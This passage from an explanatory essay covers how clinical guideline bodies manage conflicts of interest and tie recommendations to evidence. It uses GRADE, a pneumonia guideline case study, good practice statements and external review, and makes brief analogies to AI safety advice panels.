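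Under principle 8, the five members with company payments would lose their votes, leaving ten voting members. Four of those ten perform the operation for a living. If the panel has a 75 percent threshold for agreement, a recommendation needs eight votes, so any three members can block it. The four surgeons could therefore block a recommendation against their operation, although they would need other members' votes to pass one in its favor. The six members without conflicts would decide alone only if the guideline body also withheld the vote from people with substantial clinical income.

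Omitting clinical income from the definition of a conflict of interest is a serious problem because studies of mixed panels repeatedly found that doctors rate their own procedures more favourably. Readers can't interpret a statement that "a minority of members had conflicts" without knowing whether the definition includes clinical income.

### What guideline bodies put in their manuals

Many guideline bodies don't define a conflict of interest. *A cross‐sectional review of policies on conflicts of interest and funding* (Xun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) collected the manuals of 57 organisations, three-quarters of them professional societies or associations. Two manuals had no conflict policy and one mostly pointed to other organisations' policies. The remaining 54 all required disclosure, but only 19 defined a conflict of interest and 18 specified what people should disclose. Thirty-four required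 the guideline body to assess whether any disclosure amounted to a conflict. Thirty-five addressed how to manage conflicts, but six of these gave no specific measures. Twenty-eight addressed publication.

A guideline body that collects disclosure forms but never defines or assesses conflicts has done only the easiest part of managing them. The manuals' rules on funding were even less thorough. Twenty-eight manuals gave guidance on funding. Half of them required authors to state that the funders' views had not affected the recommendations, but only eight required authors to report the source of the funding. Readers can't check this statement without knowing who the funder is. Five manuals recommended restricting the funder's role, whereas the Institute of Medicine would allow funders no role. The search covered only manuals in English and ended in September 2021, so some of these gaps may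 have closed since.

Morciano and colleagues found similar gaps in the 19 policies they examined. Seven did not make clear whether people had to disclose their interests before joining a panel, and only four set criteria for deciding whether an interest was a conflict and how serious it was. They also cite an earlier study of 37 organisations, of which 17 had a conflict policy for guidelines. None of those policies met all seven of the Institute of Medicine standards that the study checked.

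A guideline body may manage conflicts better than its manual suggests, but it may also break its own rules. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2016) compared organisations' stated policies with their practice. Of 41 organisations that said most panel members must be free of conflicts, 25 had produced a guideline in which most of the panel disclosed financial relationships with companies. Three of 47 organisations that said they barred direct industry funding had published a guideline that disclosed such funding.

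The World Health Organization has done better. Wang and colleagues examined 176 of its guidelines and found that 157 reported the interests of outside contributors. Of the 57 that reported conflicts, 45 explained what the organisation had done about them. In 34 of those, it kept at least one contributor from deliberating on or writing the recommendations. None of the 176 reported commercial funding, although 48 gave no information about funding at all. Wang and colleagues suggest that oversight may explain the good record, since a standing committee reviews every guideline before publication. That fits principle 9, though a comparison with other organisations can't isolate the committee's effect. However, only three guidelines reported declarations of interest from the systematic review team, whose choices about which studies to include can affect every later step.

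AGREE II has only one item on funding and one on competing interests (22 and 23), so it can't detect most of these omissions. Xun, Estill and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Conflicts of Interest and Funding in Healthcare Guidelines*, therefore worked with 44 experts from 17 countries on a longer checklist, RIGHT-COI&F. It has 27 items, 18 on contributors' conflicts and nine on funding. Sixteen cover an organisation's general policy, such as which interests people must declare and how the organisation will assess them. The other 11 cover the individual guideline, such as what its panel members declared. A guideline body with a complete public policy only needs to report the 11 for each guideline, while one without a policy should report all 27.

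The checklist covers only reporting, so a panel made up entirely of paid consultants could complete every item truthfully. But readers of the invented knee panel's checklist could see whether the guideline body had counted five conflicts or nine. Xun and colleagues had not tested the checklist in real use when they published it.

### How common conflicts are, and how many go undeclared

Conflicts are common enough that banning them would empty many panels. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* (2013) covered 45 Danish guidelines with 254 authors. Only one guideline had a conflict statement, which named three people. The study's own checks found conflicts for another 132 authors, bringing the total to 135, or 53 percent. Most of these people were consultants, advisory board members or employees of companies, and many had taken part in companies' educational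 events. All the authors had conflicts in eight guidelines, and none did in two. The rates varied widely by specialty and were as low as 14 percent in the society for anaesthesia and intensive care.

More recent figures are no more reassuring. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* (2023) cites a 2019 systematic review which found that 45 percent of guidelines reported a financial conflict and that 32 percent of authors had undisclosed financial conflicts. *Financial Conflicts of Interest Among the Authors of the Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Murayama, 2023) used payment records published by drug companies in Japan to check the 27 people who wrote the country's 2020 guideline on rheumatoid arthritis. All 27 had received personal payments between 2016 and 2020, so the panel would fail the minority rule however its conflicts were counted. The payments totaled about $3.7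 million, with a median of roughly $102,000 per author.

Public payment records cover only payments from companies, but a British audit also looked for other interests. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the United Kingdom's health services, relies on panel members to declare their own interests. Edmondson, Patrick and colleagues (2025), in *Brief report of a pilot test of an audit tool*, checked the 48 members who worked on NICE's COVID-19 treatment guideline between March and August 2021. They searched research databases, payment registers, company records, patents and the members' professional profiles for the year each person contributed and the year before.

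The members had declared 126 interests, and the audit found another 280. Experienced NICE staff judged 75 of these likely to be relevant. They would have asked for more information about ten, and seven, all concerning academic work, would have led NICE to exclude the member from decisions. The 75 also included four company roles or fees, none of which the staff thought needed following up.

Most of the missing interests would have changed nothing, though there were many of them. Members may have remembered to report payments but not thought of their own research papers as something to declare. NICE staff judged how serious the omissions were, and everyone who wrote the report had worked for or advised NICE, so an outside team might have been harsher. The guideline was also unusual because NICE was revising it quickly during a pandemic. Edmondson and colleagues found the full search too slow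 for routine use and devised a shorter one. NICE has since changed its policy to require members to declare all potentially relevant paid employment.

### Whether conflicts change the recommendations

The best summary of the evidence is a systematic review by Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*. It covers 21 studies that compared how often documents with and without conflicts of interest favoured a drug or device. The results for financial conflicts appear below. A relative risk of 1.26 means that favourable recommendations were 26 percent more frequent in the documents with conflicts, and 1 means no difference.

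| What the studies compared | Sample | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 guidelines, 4 studies | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 reports, 4 studies | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Votes of individual committee members | 17,816 votes, 3 studies | 1.14 | 1.07 to 1.21 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 pieces, 4 studies | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
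| Reviews without a systematic search | 457 reviews, 4 studies | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four kinds of document combined | 13 studies | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

For guidelines, the confidence interval runs from slightly fewer favourable recommendations to many more, so the guideline studies alone can't establish whether conflicted authors make more of them. If the central estimate is right, nine guidelines by conflicted authors would contain about one more favourable recommendation than nine by unconflicted authors. The interval for all four kinds of document combined excludes 1, which would mean no difference, but Nejstgaard and colleagues decided to combine them only after seeing the separate results.

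The larger problem is confounding, which affected 15 of the 21 studies. Some compared documents about different drugs, or about the same drug in different patients. If companies hire more consultants for their most effective products, panels full of consultants will make more favourable recommendations because those products work better. Confounding is somewhat less of a problem for the individual votes, because members of one committee judge the same product on the same evidence. The association in those votes was small but clear. Nejstgaard and colleagues used GRADE to rate the certainty of their evidence as low or very low. In the Cochrane version, *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*, they still advise patients and doctors to prefer guidelines by authors without financial conflicts where they can.

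That advice seems reasonable, since following it takes a reader little effort. The evidence for some of the detailed rules is weaker. Nejstgaard and colleagues found no difference in effect between documents in which most authors had conflicts and documents in which a minority did, but they had few data, so a difference may exist. The limit of half the panel is a convention, and no study has shown that it is the right limit. None of the studies had data on whether a conflicted chair does more harm than a conflicted member.

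*Comparison of Recommendations Made by Committee Members with and without Financial Conflict*, a newer study with a very small sample, points the other way. It covers votes on a Japanese guideline for gout and high uric acid by 18 members without financial conflicts and eight with them. On one question, 17 of the 18 and seven of the eight favoured drug treatment. On another, two of the 18 and none of the eight favoured it. One changed vote among the eight would move that group's result by 12.5 percentage points, so the study hardly changes the overall evidence.

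Panel members' own accounts don't help much in judging whether conflicts of interest affect their recommendations. In a survey that the Institute of Medicine cites, 7 percent of guideline authors believed that their relationships with industry had affected their recommendations, while nearly 20 percent believed this of their co-authors. The gap probably arises because people notice bias in others more readily than in themselves, though a few authors could also have shaped many colleagues' impressions. If people do overlook their own bias, the explanation each member gives under standard 2.2 will tend to understate the problem.

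Even a panel whose members have no conflicts of interest may be grading trials that the manufacturer designed and reviews that its consultants wrote. Nejstgaard and colleagues cite two other reviews on the effect of such conflicts in research. In one, studies with industry funding, mostly trials, reached favourable conclusions more often (relative risk 1.34, interval 1.19 to 1.51). In the other, so did systematic reviews that had industry funding or whose authors had conflicts of interest (relative risk 1.98, interval 1.26 to 3.11).

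### Attachment to one's own ideas

Conflicts of interest can be intellectual as well as financial. A researcher who has argued for a treatment for 20 years would find it embarrassing to vote against it. The Institute of Medicine quotes a definition of intellectual conflicts as academic activities that create "an attachment to a specific point of view" strong enough to unduly affect judgment. These activities include writing a publication, or working on a research grant, that is directly related to a recommendation under consideration.

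Almost everyone worth consulting has an intellectual conflict of interest. The person who ran the best trial of a drug has one about that drug, but also knows why a third of the patients dropped out. Nejstgaard and colleagues object to extending the term "conflict of interest" to personal beliefs and schools of thought, since no researcher is free of preconceptions. If every opinion counted as a conflict, a guideline body could ask people to declare their conflicts but could not exclude them on those grounds, because nobody would be left to appoint.

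Evidence that intellectual conflicts alter guidelines is also scarce. Brems, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Intellectual conflicts of interest among cardiology and pulmonology clinical practice guidelines*, note that researchers know little about these conflicts compared with financial ones. Nejstgaard and colleagues found one relevant study, of 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Panels that included a radiologist were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening (relative risk 2.10, interval 0.92 to 4.77). The interval is wide, and the study can't separate the effect of professional conviction from that of income, because radiologists earn money from mammograms.

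A guideline body can set a workable rule on conflicts of interest by asking members about specific work rather than their general outlook. It can check whether a member wrote one of the studies that the panel is about to grade. The NICE audit, for example, found most of the undeclared interests in a database of medical papers. Beliefs are much harder to check. Among the 57 World Health Organization guidelines that reported conflicts, 35 mentioned related research or presentations and none mentioned political, religious or ideological beliefs, although some contributors very likely held beliefs that mattered.

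The practical objection to strict rules is that they exclude the people who know most. The Institute of Medicine conceded that some experts "may simply be without substitutes", since they may know things about a study's design and conduct that are hard to find elsewhere. It suggested that these experts usually advise the panel as consultants and comment on drafts, but not serve as members. According to *Developing clinical practice guidelines*, the World Health Organization handled the problem in a guideline on avian influenza by having methodologists without conflicts prepare the evidence summaries and chair the committee. The same objection applies to rules that would keep AI company employees off panels that write safety advice.

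Experts with conflicts of interest can still tell a panel, without having a vote, that a dose is obsolete or an outcome was badly recorded. The panel does lose something by withholding the vote if it needs their judgment, for example in weighing a modest benefit against a rare harm, but that is also the kind of judgment a conflict of interest can most easily influence.

### The antithrombotic guideline

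The American College of Chest Physicians applied this reasoning in the ninth edition of its guideline on antithrombotic drugs, which prevent and treat blood clots. The doctoral thesis *Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Neumann, 2014) describes the policy. Methodologists without conflicts had primary responsibility for the recommendations. Specialists with financial or intellectual conflicts could help to prepare, summarise and interpret the evidence, but they were supposed to stay out of the final deliberations on the direction and strength of any recommendation on which they had a conflict.

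Each panellist made separate disclosures for each recommendation. This took a lot of paperwork, but it let a member with a conflict over one drug still vote on everything else. The policy also classed conflicts as primary or secondary, and only primary ones led to restrictions. Akl, El-Hachem and colleagues, in *Considering intellectual, in addition to financial, conflicts of interest proved important*, analysed 4,030 disclosures that 102 panellists made for 431 recommendations. For the typical recommendation, no panellist disclosed a primary conflict, whether financial or intellectual. At most, five panellists disclosed primary financial conflicts on any one recommendation, and seven disclosed primary intellectual ones.

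Those figures weaken the objection that strict rules deprive a panel of expertise. The policy excluded few or no people from most recommendations, even in a field with many drug companies. But the panellists reported their own interests, and people elsewhere have left a good deal out of such reports. The few people the policy excluded may also have been the leading experts on the question.

Akl and colleagues found that 37 of the 102 panellists had a primary intellectual conflict but no primary financial one on at least one recommendation. A policy that covered only financial conflicts would have let them vote. These conflicts affected 63 of the 431 recommendations, about 15 percent.

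Neumann, Akl and Guyatt report in *Exploring the experiences with a new policy for managing conflict of interest* that methodologists and specialists were both uneasy beforehand about their roles and disagreed about how the policy would affect the guideline's quality. Panellists settled some controversies at the final conference by anonymous electronic voting. Neumann's analysis of those votes found low compliance with the policy, evidently because some panellists with conflicts voted.

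Private voting protects junior members from pressure, but in this case it also protected members who ignored the rules. A guideline body could keep votes secret and still enforce the rules by issuing ballots for each recommendation only to the people entitled to vote on it. A separate oversight committee, as in principle 9, could keep the list of eligible voters.

Guyatt and Akl, who helped evaluate the policy, had also helped to propose it in 2010, and Guyatt supervised Neumann's thesis. The evaluators therefore had an intellectual conflict under the definition of that term. They still reported low compliance, an unwelcome finding that is more believable than a favourable one would have been. The approach has since influenced other projects. Honein-Abouhaidar, El Rayes and colleagues (2020), in *Views Towards a Novel Conflict of Interest Management Approach*, write that the 2017 Canadian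 guideline on opioids sought a voting panel with no financial or intellectual conflicts.

Agoritsas, Neumann and colleagues (2017), in *Guideline conflict of interest management and methodology heavily impacts on the strength*, compared two editions of the antithrombotic guideline and concluded that conflict management and methodology together heavily affected the strength of the recommendations. Because both changed between editions, the comparison can't show how much of the effect came from removing conflicted experts' votes. As recently as August 2026, *The Elephant in the Operating Room*, an article on company payments to surgeons, described the effect of measures for managing conflicts as unknown. Compulsory public disclosure has slightly better support, since payments in the United States became fewer and smaller after it began, though other causes may have contributed.

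## How a recommendation must be tied to its evidence

A panel with no conflicts of interest can still misread its evidence, or give firmer advice than the evidence supports. Standards 4, 5 and 6 require a guideline body to lay out the steps from the studies to its advice, so that readers who disagree can find the step they dispute. The American Thoracic Society's *Diagnosis and Management of Community-acquired Pneumonia* (2025), on pneumonia caught outside hospital, is a useful test case because its panel set out to follow the Institute of Medicine's standards and published much of its reasoning.

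### What the three standards require

Under standard 4.1, panels should use systematic reviews that meet the standards of the Institute's companion committee. Under standard 4.2, when reviewers do a review specifically for one guideline, they and the panel should discuss the scope, approach and output of both the review and the guideline development.

These discussions can improve a review, but they can also bias it. The pneumonia panel wanted to know whether patients can safely stop antibiotics before the fifth day, and its reviewers first included 13 studies. But one of the drugs, azithromycin, stays in the body so long that a three-day course works for five days or slightly more. The team therefore counted days of effect instead of days of treatment, which removed several studies and left four trials. A reviewer who knew only statistics might have missed the problem. But a team that changes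 its entry rules after seeing the studies could also drop results it doesn't like. The guideline reports the change and the reason for it, so readers can at least judge for themselves.

Under standard 5.1, each recommendation should come with:

- an explanation of the reasoning, which covers the potential benefits and harms, the evidence and its gaps, and the part played by values, opinion, theory and clinical experience;
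- a rating of confidence in the evidence;
- a rating of the strength of the recommendation;
- a description and explanation of any differences of opinion.

For most of its recommendations, the pneumonia panel listed factors that should make a doctor more or less inclined to follow them, such as obesity, which makes ultrasound images harder to obtain. The panel stated that the list came from clinical experience, observational studies and reasoning about the disease, and that no good comparative studies supported it. A panel may be tempted to leave out the role of opinion, since admitting to it can look like weakness.

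The panel also published its votes. Only 11 of 16 members favoured short courses of antibiotics for hospital patients whose pneumonia was not severe. Members also voted on which of 17 other conditions might justify antibiotics for a patient who tests positive for a virus but is well enough to stay at home. Of those voting, 82 percent chose chronic lung disease other than asthma, 29 percent chose diabetes and 12 percent chose obesity. These counts show how divided the panel was, but standard 5.1 also requires an explanation of why members disagreed, which the counts don't provide.

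Standard 6 says that a recommendation should follow a standardised form and specify precisely what to do and in what circumstances (6.1), and that a strong recommendation should be worded so that compliance can be evaluated (6.2). "Consider a longer course in sicker patients" would fail 6.2, because no medical record could show that a doctor had not considered it. The pneumonia panel instead advised five or more days of antibiotics for adults in hospital with severe pneumonia who reach clinical stability. It defined severe pneumonia by two major and nine minor criteria, and stability by measurements such as temperature and heart rate, so an auditor could count from patients' charts how often doctors complied.

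Yet that recommendation begins with "we suggest", although the panel rated it strong and, under the panel's own key, those words are only for conditional recommendations. A doctor who missed the label in brackets would think the advice was optional.

Standard 6.2 is right to cover only strong recommendations. When a recommendation is conditional, some well-informed patients will decline the treatment, so a hospital where every patient receives it may be giving worse care than one where some don't. According to the pneumonia panel's key, performance measures for conditional recommendations should assess whether doctors and patients discussed the options properly.

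### From a body of studies to a rating

Before rating its certainty, a panel has to choose between asking whether a treatment has any effect and asking whether the effect is large enough to matter (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *Core GRADE 2*). The second question needs a minimal important difference, the smallest change in an outcome that patients would consider important. The panel then rates how confident it is that the true effect lies on one side of that threshold.

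The threshold has to be an absolute number. A drug that halves a risk might cut it from 40 percent to 20 percent in one group of patients and from 2 percent to 1 percent in another. Many people would put up with unpleasant side effects for the first benefit but not for the second.

The pneumonia panel's work on corticosteroids, drugs that reduce inflammation, is an example of how the steps fit together. Before the review, the panel named four outcomes as critical: death, treatment failure, clinical stability and adverse drug events. The reviewers found 15 usable randomised trials and used six of them to analyse severe pneumonia. In those six, 15.1 percent of patients died without steroids, compared with 9.8 percent with them, a relative risk of 0.62 (95 percent confidence interval 0.41 to 0.94).

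Of 1,000 patients with severe pneumonia, about 151 would die without steroids. Multiplying 151 by 0.62 gives 94 deaths with steroids, or 57 fewer. The ends of the interval give 89 and 9 fewer deaths. (Subtracting the two percentages gives 53 instead of 57, because a meta-analysis weights the trials before combining them.) The panel expressed the same result as one death prevented for every 17 patients treated.

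The panel's evidence summary gives a relative risk of 1.12 for adverse events (interval 0.69 to 1.82) but no number of patients. The baseline in the table, 200 of every 1,000 patients having an adverse event without steroids, is therefore only illustrative.

| Outcome per 1,000 patients with severe pneumonia | Without steroids | With steroids | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 151 | 94 | 57 fewer (89 fewer to 9 fewer) |
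| Patients with an adverse event | 200 (assumed) | 224 | 24 more (62 fewer to 164 more) |

The rating started at high because the evidence came from randomised trials, but imprecision can lower it. If the smallest important difference is five deaths per 1,000, the whole interval for deaths lies beyond that threshold and the rating stays where it is. If the threshold is ten, the interval crosses it and the rating drops a level. Guyatt and colleagues make the same point with another review of steroids for pneumonia, which found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 (52 fewer to 6 fewer). The panel's view of what matters to patients therefore affects the certainty rating as well as the recommendation.

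The panel usually lowers the rating by two levels when an interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. The interval for adverse events in the table would lead to this reduction on most plausible thresholds. Large effects need a further check even when the interval does not cross the threshold, because small trials can show large effects by chance. The panel compares the number of patients to the optimal information size, which is roughly the number that one properly designed trial would need, and lowers the rating if there are too few.

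The pneumonia panel said it rated the evidence low because the results were inconsistent. One trial found a significant reduction in deaths and another did not. The panel suggested several explanations: the successful trial had started treatment earlier, selected patients with failing lungs, excluded those with influenza and included more women. None was certain enough for doctors to know exactly which patients benefit.

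The panel set the strength of its recommendation by weighing the reduction in deaths against the harms, mainly high blood sugar, and considering whether treatment was feasible and acceptable to patients. The table's central estimates clearly favour treatment, with 57 fewer deaths and 24 more patients with an adverse event, but the data are also compatible with nine fewer deaths and 164 more patients with an adverse event. The panel made a conditional recommendation in favour of steroids, with 15 of 16 votes.

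### The same estimate with two different strengths

The Society of Critical Care Medicine had answered the same question the year before. *Guidelines on Use of Corticosteroids in Sepsis, Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* (Chaudhuri, Nei and Rochwerg, 2024) reports a strong recommendation for steroids in severe bacterial pneumonia. The American Academy of Family Physicians gives the relative risk behind that recommendation as 0.62, the same figure the thoracic society's panel found. The table shows both panels' results applied to the same 151 expected deaths.

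| | Critical care society, 2024 | Thoracic society, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk of death in severe pneumonia | 0.62 (0.45 to 0.85) | 0.62 (0.41 to 0.94) |
| Deaths prevented per 1,000 patients | 57 (23 to 83) | 57 (9 to 89) |
| Certainty of evidence | Moderate | Low |
| Advice for severe pneumonia | Strong, in favour | Conditional, in favour |
| Advice for less severe pneumonia | No recommendation | Strong, against |

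The two panels had the same best estimate, but their intervals differed. With a threshold of ten deaths per 1,000, only the 2025 panel would have to lower its rating for imprecision. The advice differed because one panel rated the evidence a level higher. Under the general rule in *Core GRADE 7*, moderate certainty permits a strong recommendation and low certainty normally doesn't. A doctor who followed the first guideline would give steroids to nearly every patient with severe pneumonia, while one who followed the second would weigh up each case.

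Chaudhuri and colleagues' panel also had moderate certainty about steroids for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a dangerous form of lung failure, but made only a conditional recommendation. According to emDocs' *Guideline Updates*, the panel rated harms separately, concluding that steroids "probably" increase high blood sugar (moderate certainty) and "may" increase secondary infections (low certainty). In GRADE's plain-language summaries, such words indicate the level of certainty.

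Newer results have not settled which panel was right. After the thoracic society's panel finished its review, one trial found that a fixed dose of the steroid hydrocortisone did not reduce short-term deaths. An analysis of patients with septic shock from pneumonia found a benefit from hydrocortisone combined with a second steroid, and a later meta-analysis that included both trials still favoured steroids overall. The mixed results fit the lower certainty rating somewhat better, but they don't show that the earlier panel's advice harmed patients.

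GRADE deliberately leaves room for judgment. Clarity Research's *Core GRADE*, which answers users' questions about the method, describes ratings as "educated, thoughtful gestalts" of the people who make them. These ratings differ from mere expert opinion because GRADE panels have to give reasons that other people can dispute.

The pneumonia guideline's advice on lung ultrasound is open to dispute. The panel judged ultrasound an acceptable alternative to a chest X-ray based on 11 studies, all of patients who had also needed a CT scan. Doctors often order a CT scan because an X-ray has missed a suspected pneumonia, so these studies probably make X-rays look worse than they are. The panel acknowledged the problem and warned readers to interpret the results with "extreme caution", but it did not mark the evidence down for indirectness. Doing so would have lowered the evidence's rating from low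 to very low, which seems to fit that warning better.

Some guideline bodies say they used GRADE but leave out steps or change them. *What is GRADE?*, from the GRADE Working Group, lists the minimum requirements for saying that a guideline used GRADE. A panel should rate each critical or important outcome, consider every reason for raising or lowering certainty, and give explicit judgments on the criteria behind its recommendation. The group discourages "modified GRADE" systems. According to *Striving for High‐Quality Clinical Guidelines*, one medical journal has gone further and made strict adherence a condition of publishing a guideline.

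### When the search finds nothing

In fields such as rare cancers, the Institute of Medicine allows a review that finds no good studies to meet standard 4. Standard 5 still applies in full, so the panel must explain its reasoning completely and provide both ratings. Any young field, including AI safety, could follow the same rule.

The pneumonia panel had to do this when it asked whether patients who test positive for a respiratory virus should also receive antibiotics. Antibiotics do nothing against viruses, but some of these patients also have a bacterial infection, and no test reliably identifies them. The search produced 3,895 articles. The reviewers read 27 in full, and none met their criteria. They widened the search to indirect evidence and again found nothing.

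The panel still made four recommendations, using epidemiology, knowledge of how the disease works and members' own experience. It rated the quality of the evidence very low and made every recommendation conditional. It advised against antibiotics for most people treated at home, because a delay was unlikely to do serious harm. It advised giving them to people treated at home who had certain other illnesses and to everyone in hospital. Under GRADE, agreement among experts is not a substitute for studies, and the panel kept its recommendation of antibiotics for severe pneumonia conditional, citing the absence of comparative evidence, even though all 15 voting members agreed on it.

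The Infectious Diseases Society of America supplied half of the 18 panel members but did not approve the guideline, because it disagreed with some of the advice on antibiotics for patients with positive virus tests. Since the panel had reported that it found no relevant studies, doctors could at least see that the two societies differed over judgment rather than over a trial that one of them had missed.

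### Good practice statements

Sometimes a panel finds no trials of a practice because nobody would run one. *GRADE Good Practice Statements* (Norris, 2024) gives the example of cleaning the skin with antiseptic before an injection. A panel that looked for direct evidence might find almost none, rate its certainty very low, and merely suggest something that nobody doubts. GRADE therefore allows a good practice statement, which carries no formal rating of the evidence. The panel must be confident that the advice does much more good than harm, and that collecting the indirect evidence would waste its time. An early test was whether the opposite advice would sound "bizarre or laughable".

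Norris argues that panels misuse good practice statements in two ways. Some review the research, find it too weak for the strong recommendation they wanted, and issue a good practice statement instead. This removes the low rating of the evidence but leaves the advice just as firm. Other panels put obvious advice through the full process of reviewing and rating evidence. Of the World Health Organization's strong recommendations based on low or very low certainty evidence, 18 percent should have been good practice statements.

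Norris attributes part of the problem to GRADE itself. Advice on screening often depends on a chain of evidence that the test finds the disease, early treatment works, and the harms are tolerable. Good studies may support each link, but panels tend to rate the whole chain as indirect and therefore low-certainty. They may then use a good practice statement to avoid a conditional recommendation that seems too weak. Norris would replace good practice statements with several types of statement, based on research, scientific fundamentals, practical experience, ethics or professional norms. If a question calls for a review of research, the panel should issue an ordinary recommendation, even if the review finds little evidence.

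The GRADE group kept good practice statements as a category but tightened the rules for them. *GRADE Guidance* (Dewidar, Akl and colleagues, 2026) divides them into three kinds: those grounded in ethics and human rights, in essential principles and practices, and in established scientific evidence. Under the guidance, panels should work through five screening questions and consider the consequences of following the statement, using the relevant criteria for ordinary recommendations. A new reporting tool helps them record their reasons. Pablo Alonso, a co-author, said in IR Sant Pau's *New Criteria Established to Distinguish Good Practice Statements and Evidence-Based Recommendations* that guidelines had for years included such statements without enough justification.

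The third category is the easiest to abuse, since a panel can call the science established without having reviewed it. Written reasons will make that easier to spot. The group developed the new rules from examples and discussion at its meetings, so we don't yet know whether different panels will apply them the same way.

### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

Panels often make strong recommendations from low certainty evidence, which GRADE generally advises against. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* examined 202 recommendations in eight national guidelines. Almost three-quarters were strong, and 64 percent of the strong ones rested on low or very low certainty evidence. A panel that is unsure how much a treatment helps or harms can rarely be sure that the help outweighs the harm. Doctors also seem to respond to the label, since strong recommendations from the World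 Health Organization are adopted more often than conditional ones.

GRADE's defenders reply that a strong recommendation can be right when the panel would have little to regret if later research proved it wrong. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* sets out five such situations:

- A treatment might save lives in a deadly illness. For avian influenza, the World Health Organization strongly recommended the antiviral oseltamivir on indirect evidence from seasonal flu.
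- The benefit is doubtful but the harm is well established, as with one drug combination for scarring of the lungs.
- Two options seem about equally effective, and one is clearly safer or cheaper. For an early stomach lymphoma, antibiotics against the bacterium involved seem to work as well as radiotherapy and do less harm.
- Two options are known to work equally well, but one might be more dangerous. Some newer anticoagulants may harm an unborn child, so a panel advised against them in pregnancy.
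- A treatment might do catastrophic harm. Testosterone may speed the spread of prostate cancer, so a panel advised against it for men with the disease.

Most of the strong recommendations based on weak evidence in the eight national guidelines fitted one of these situations, which supports the reply. But the panels didn't say so in any of the guidelines. Researchers matched the recommendations to the situations afterwards, and a generous reader can probably find a justification that the panel never considered.

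The five situations don't justify every such recommendation. *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines* judged 91 of 104 appropriate in guidelines that used GRADE, but only 19 of 504 in guidelines on traditional Chinese medicine. The exceptions are therefore narrow enough to be useful, provided panels state which one they rely on.

Both of the pneumonia panel's strong recommendations rested on low-certainty evidence, and the panel gave its reason beside each. It advised against steroids in less severe pneumonia because they raise blood sugar, and it reported robust evidence for that harm. This fits the case of doubtful benefit and established harm, although the trials showed no significant increase in adverse events overall. The panel also recommended at least five days of antibiotics in severe pneumonia, because the trials of shorter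 courses had left out these patients and it feared that too little treatment could kill them. According to the panel's key, policy makers should use a strong recommendation to measure performance only if the certainty of its evidence is high or moderate, so neither recommendation should be used that way.

### Whether every recommendation is conditional

In *Why all clinical guideline recommendations are ‘Conditional’*, Wyer, Gabbay and Suh (2024) object to the distinction between strong and conditional recommendations. They argue that even a strong recommendation depends on the patient and the setting, because doctors don't apply recommendations as written. Experienced doctors work from "mindlines", a shared and largely unspoken sense of what to do that comes from training, colleagues, reading and local circumstances, and they adapt new advice to fit it. Wyer and colleagues also estimate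 that it takes eight to eleven years to get from planning a trial to publishing a guideline, by which time practice may have changed.

Wyer and colleagues acknowledge that the first part of the argument uses "conditional" in a wider sense than GRADE does. In GRADE, a strong recommendation means that nearly all informed patients in a given situation would want the treatment, and a conditional one means that a sizable minority would not. Doctors can adapt both kinds to their circumstances. The pneumonia panel warned that nobody, including insurers and courts, should treat any of its recommendations as a mandate. If every recommendation were called conditional, doctors could not tell which advice nearly all patients would accept and which needs a longer conversation. Wyer and colleagues also describe strong recommendations as rare, but a large majority of the recommendations in the eight national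 guidelines were strong.

Wyer and colleagues' point about time is harder to answer, because neither of GRADE's ratings indicates how soon the advice is likely to change. They would reserve strong recommendations for well-researched questions on which practice is unlikely to change soon. Steroids for severe pneumonia would not have qualified. In 2019 the thoracic and infectious diseases societies jointly suggested not using them routinely, with moderate certainty. In 2024 the critical care society strongly recommended them, also with moderate certainty. Parts of a major trial were still running when the thoracic society published its own advice in 2025.

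## External review, public comment and updating

Readers can better judge whether a guideline's advice is still current if they know how old its evidence is. The Institute of Medicine's standard 8.1 calls for every guideline to state its publication date, the date of its systematic review and a proposed date for reviewing the guideline again. The date of the systematic review is easy to overlook, but a guideline published this month may rest on a search run two years ago.

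These dates come near the end of a series of records under standards 1, 7 and 8. If a guideline body keeps and publishes all the records, an outsider can follow a guideline from its funding to its next revision.

| Record | Standard | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| How the guideline body developed and funded the guideline | 1.1 | Yes |
| The draft, open for comment during or just after external review | 7.4 | Yes |
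| Who reviewed the draft | 7.1 and 7.2 | Only if the reviewers agree |
| What the panel changed or refused to change after each comment, and why | 7.3 | Not specified |
| Dates of publication, systematic review and next review | 8.1 | Yes, in the guideline |

The fourth record is the most informative, but standard 7.3 requires only that the panel keep it in writing, not that it be published. In its commentary, the Institute suggests a table listing every comment, any resulting change, and the panel's reasons. It calls public access to this information important and notes that some guideline bodies post theirs online.

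### Reviewers and their names

Under standard 7.1, reviewers should include scientific and clinical experts, organisations, government agencies, patients and members of the public. The Institute particularly wanted reviewers who were likely to object, including companies whose products the guideline covers.

The Institute also advised panels to judge objections by the same rules they had applied to their own work. If a panel based a recommendation on expert opinion, disagreement from other experts may be enough reason to revise it. If the panel required randomised trials, it should not revise a recommendation because of strong opinions or many weaker studies.

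Standard 7.2 looks out of place among rules on openness. The Institute wanted guideline bodies to publish panel members' conflicts of interest but keep the authorship of external reviews confidential unless the reviewer waives confidentiality. The rule covers organisations as well as individuals, and the Institute gives no reason for the rule in its discussion of external review.

The best argument for confidentiality is that it makes reviewers more candid. Specialists in one disease tend to know each other, and a young researcher may depend on the panel's chair for a reference or a grant. If reviewers must sign their comments, some will soften them and others will decline to review. Panels use private voting for much the same reason.

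However, readers can't tell whether a recommendation became more favourable to a product because a statistician found an error or because the manufacturer complained. Standard 2 covers the interests of panel members but not those of reviewers, so a company that could never have a seat on the panel might still influence the text without readers knowing. The same problem arises when AI companies comment on drafts of safety codes written for them.

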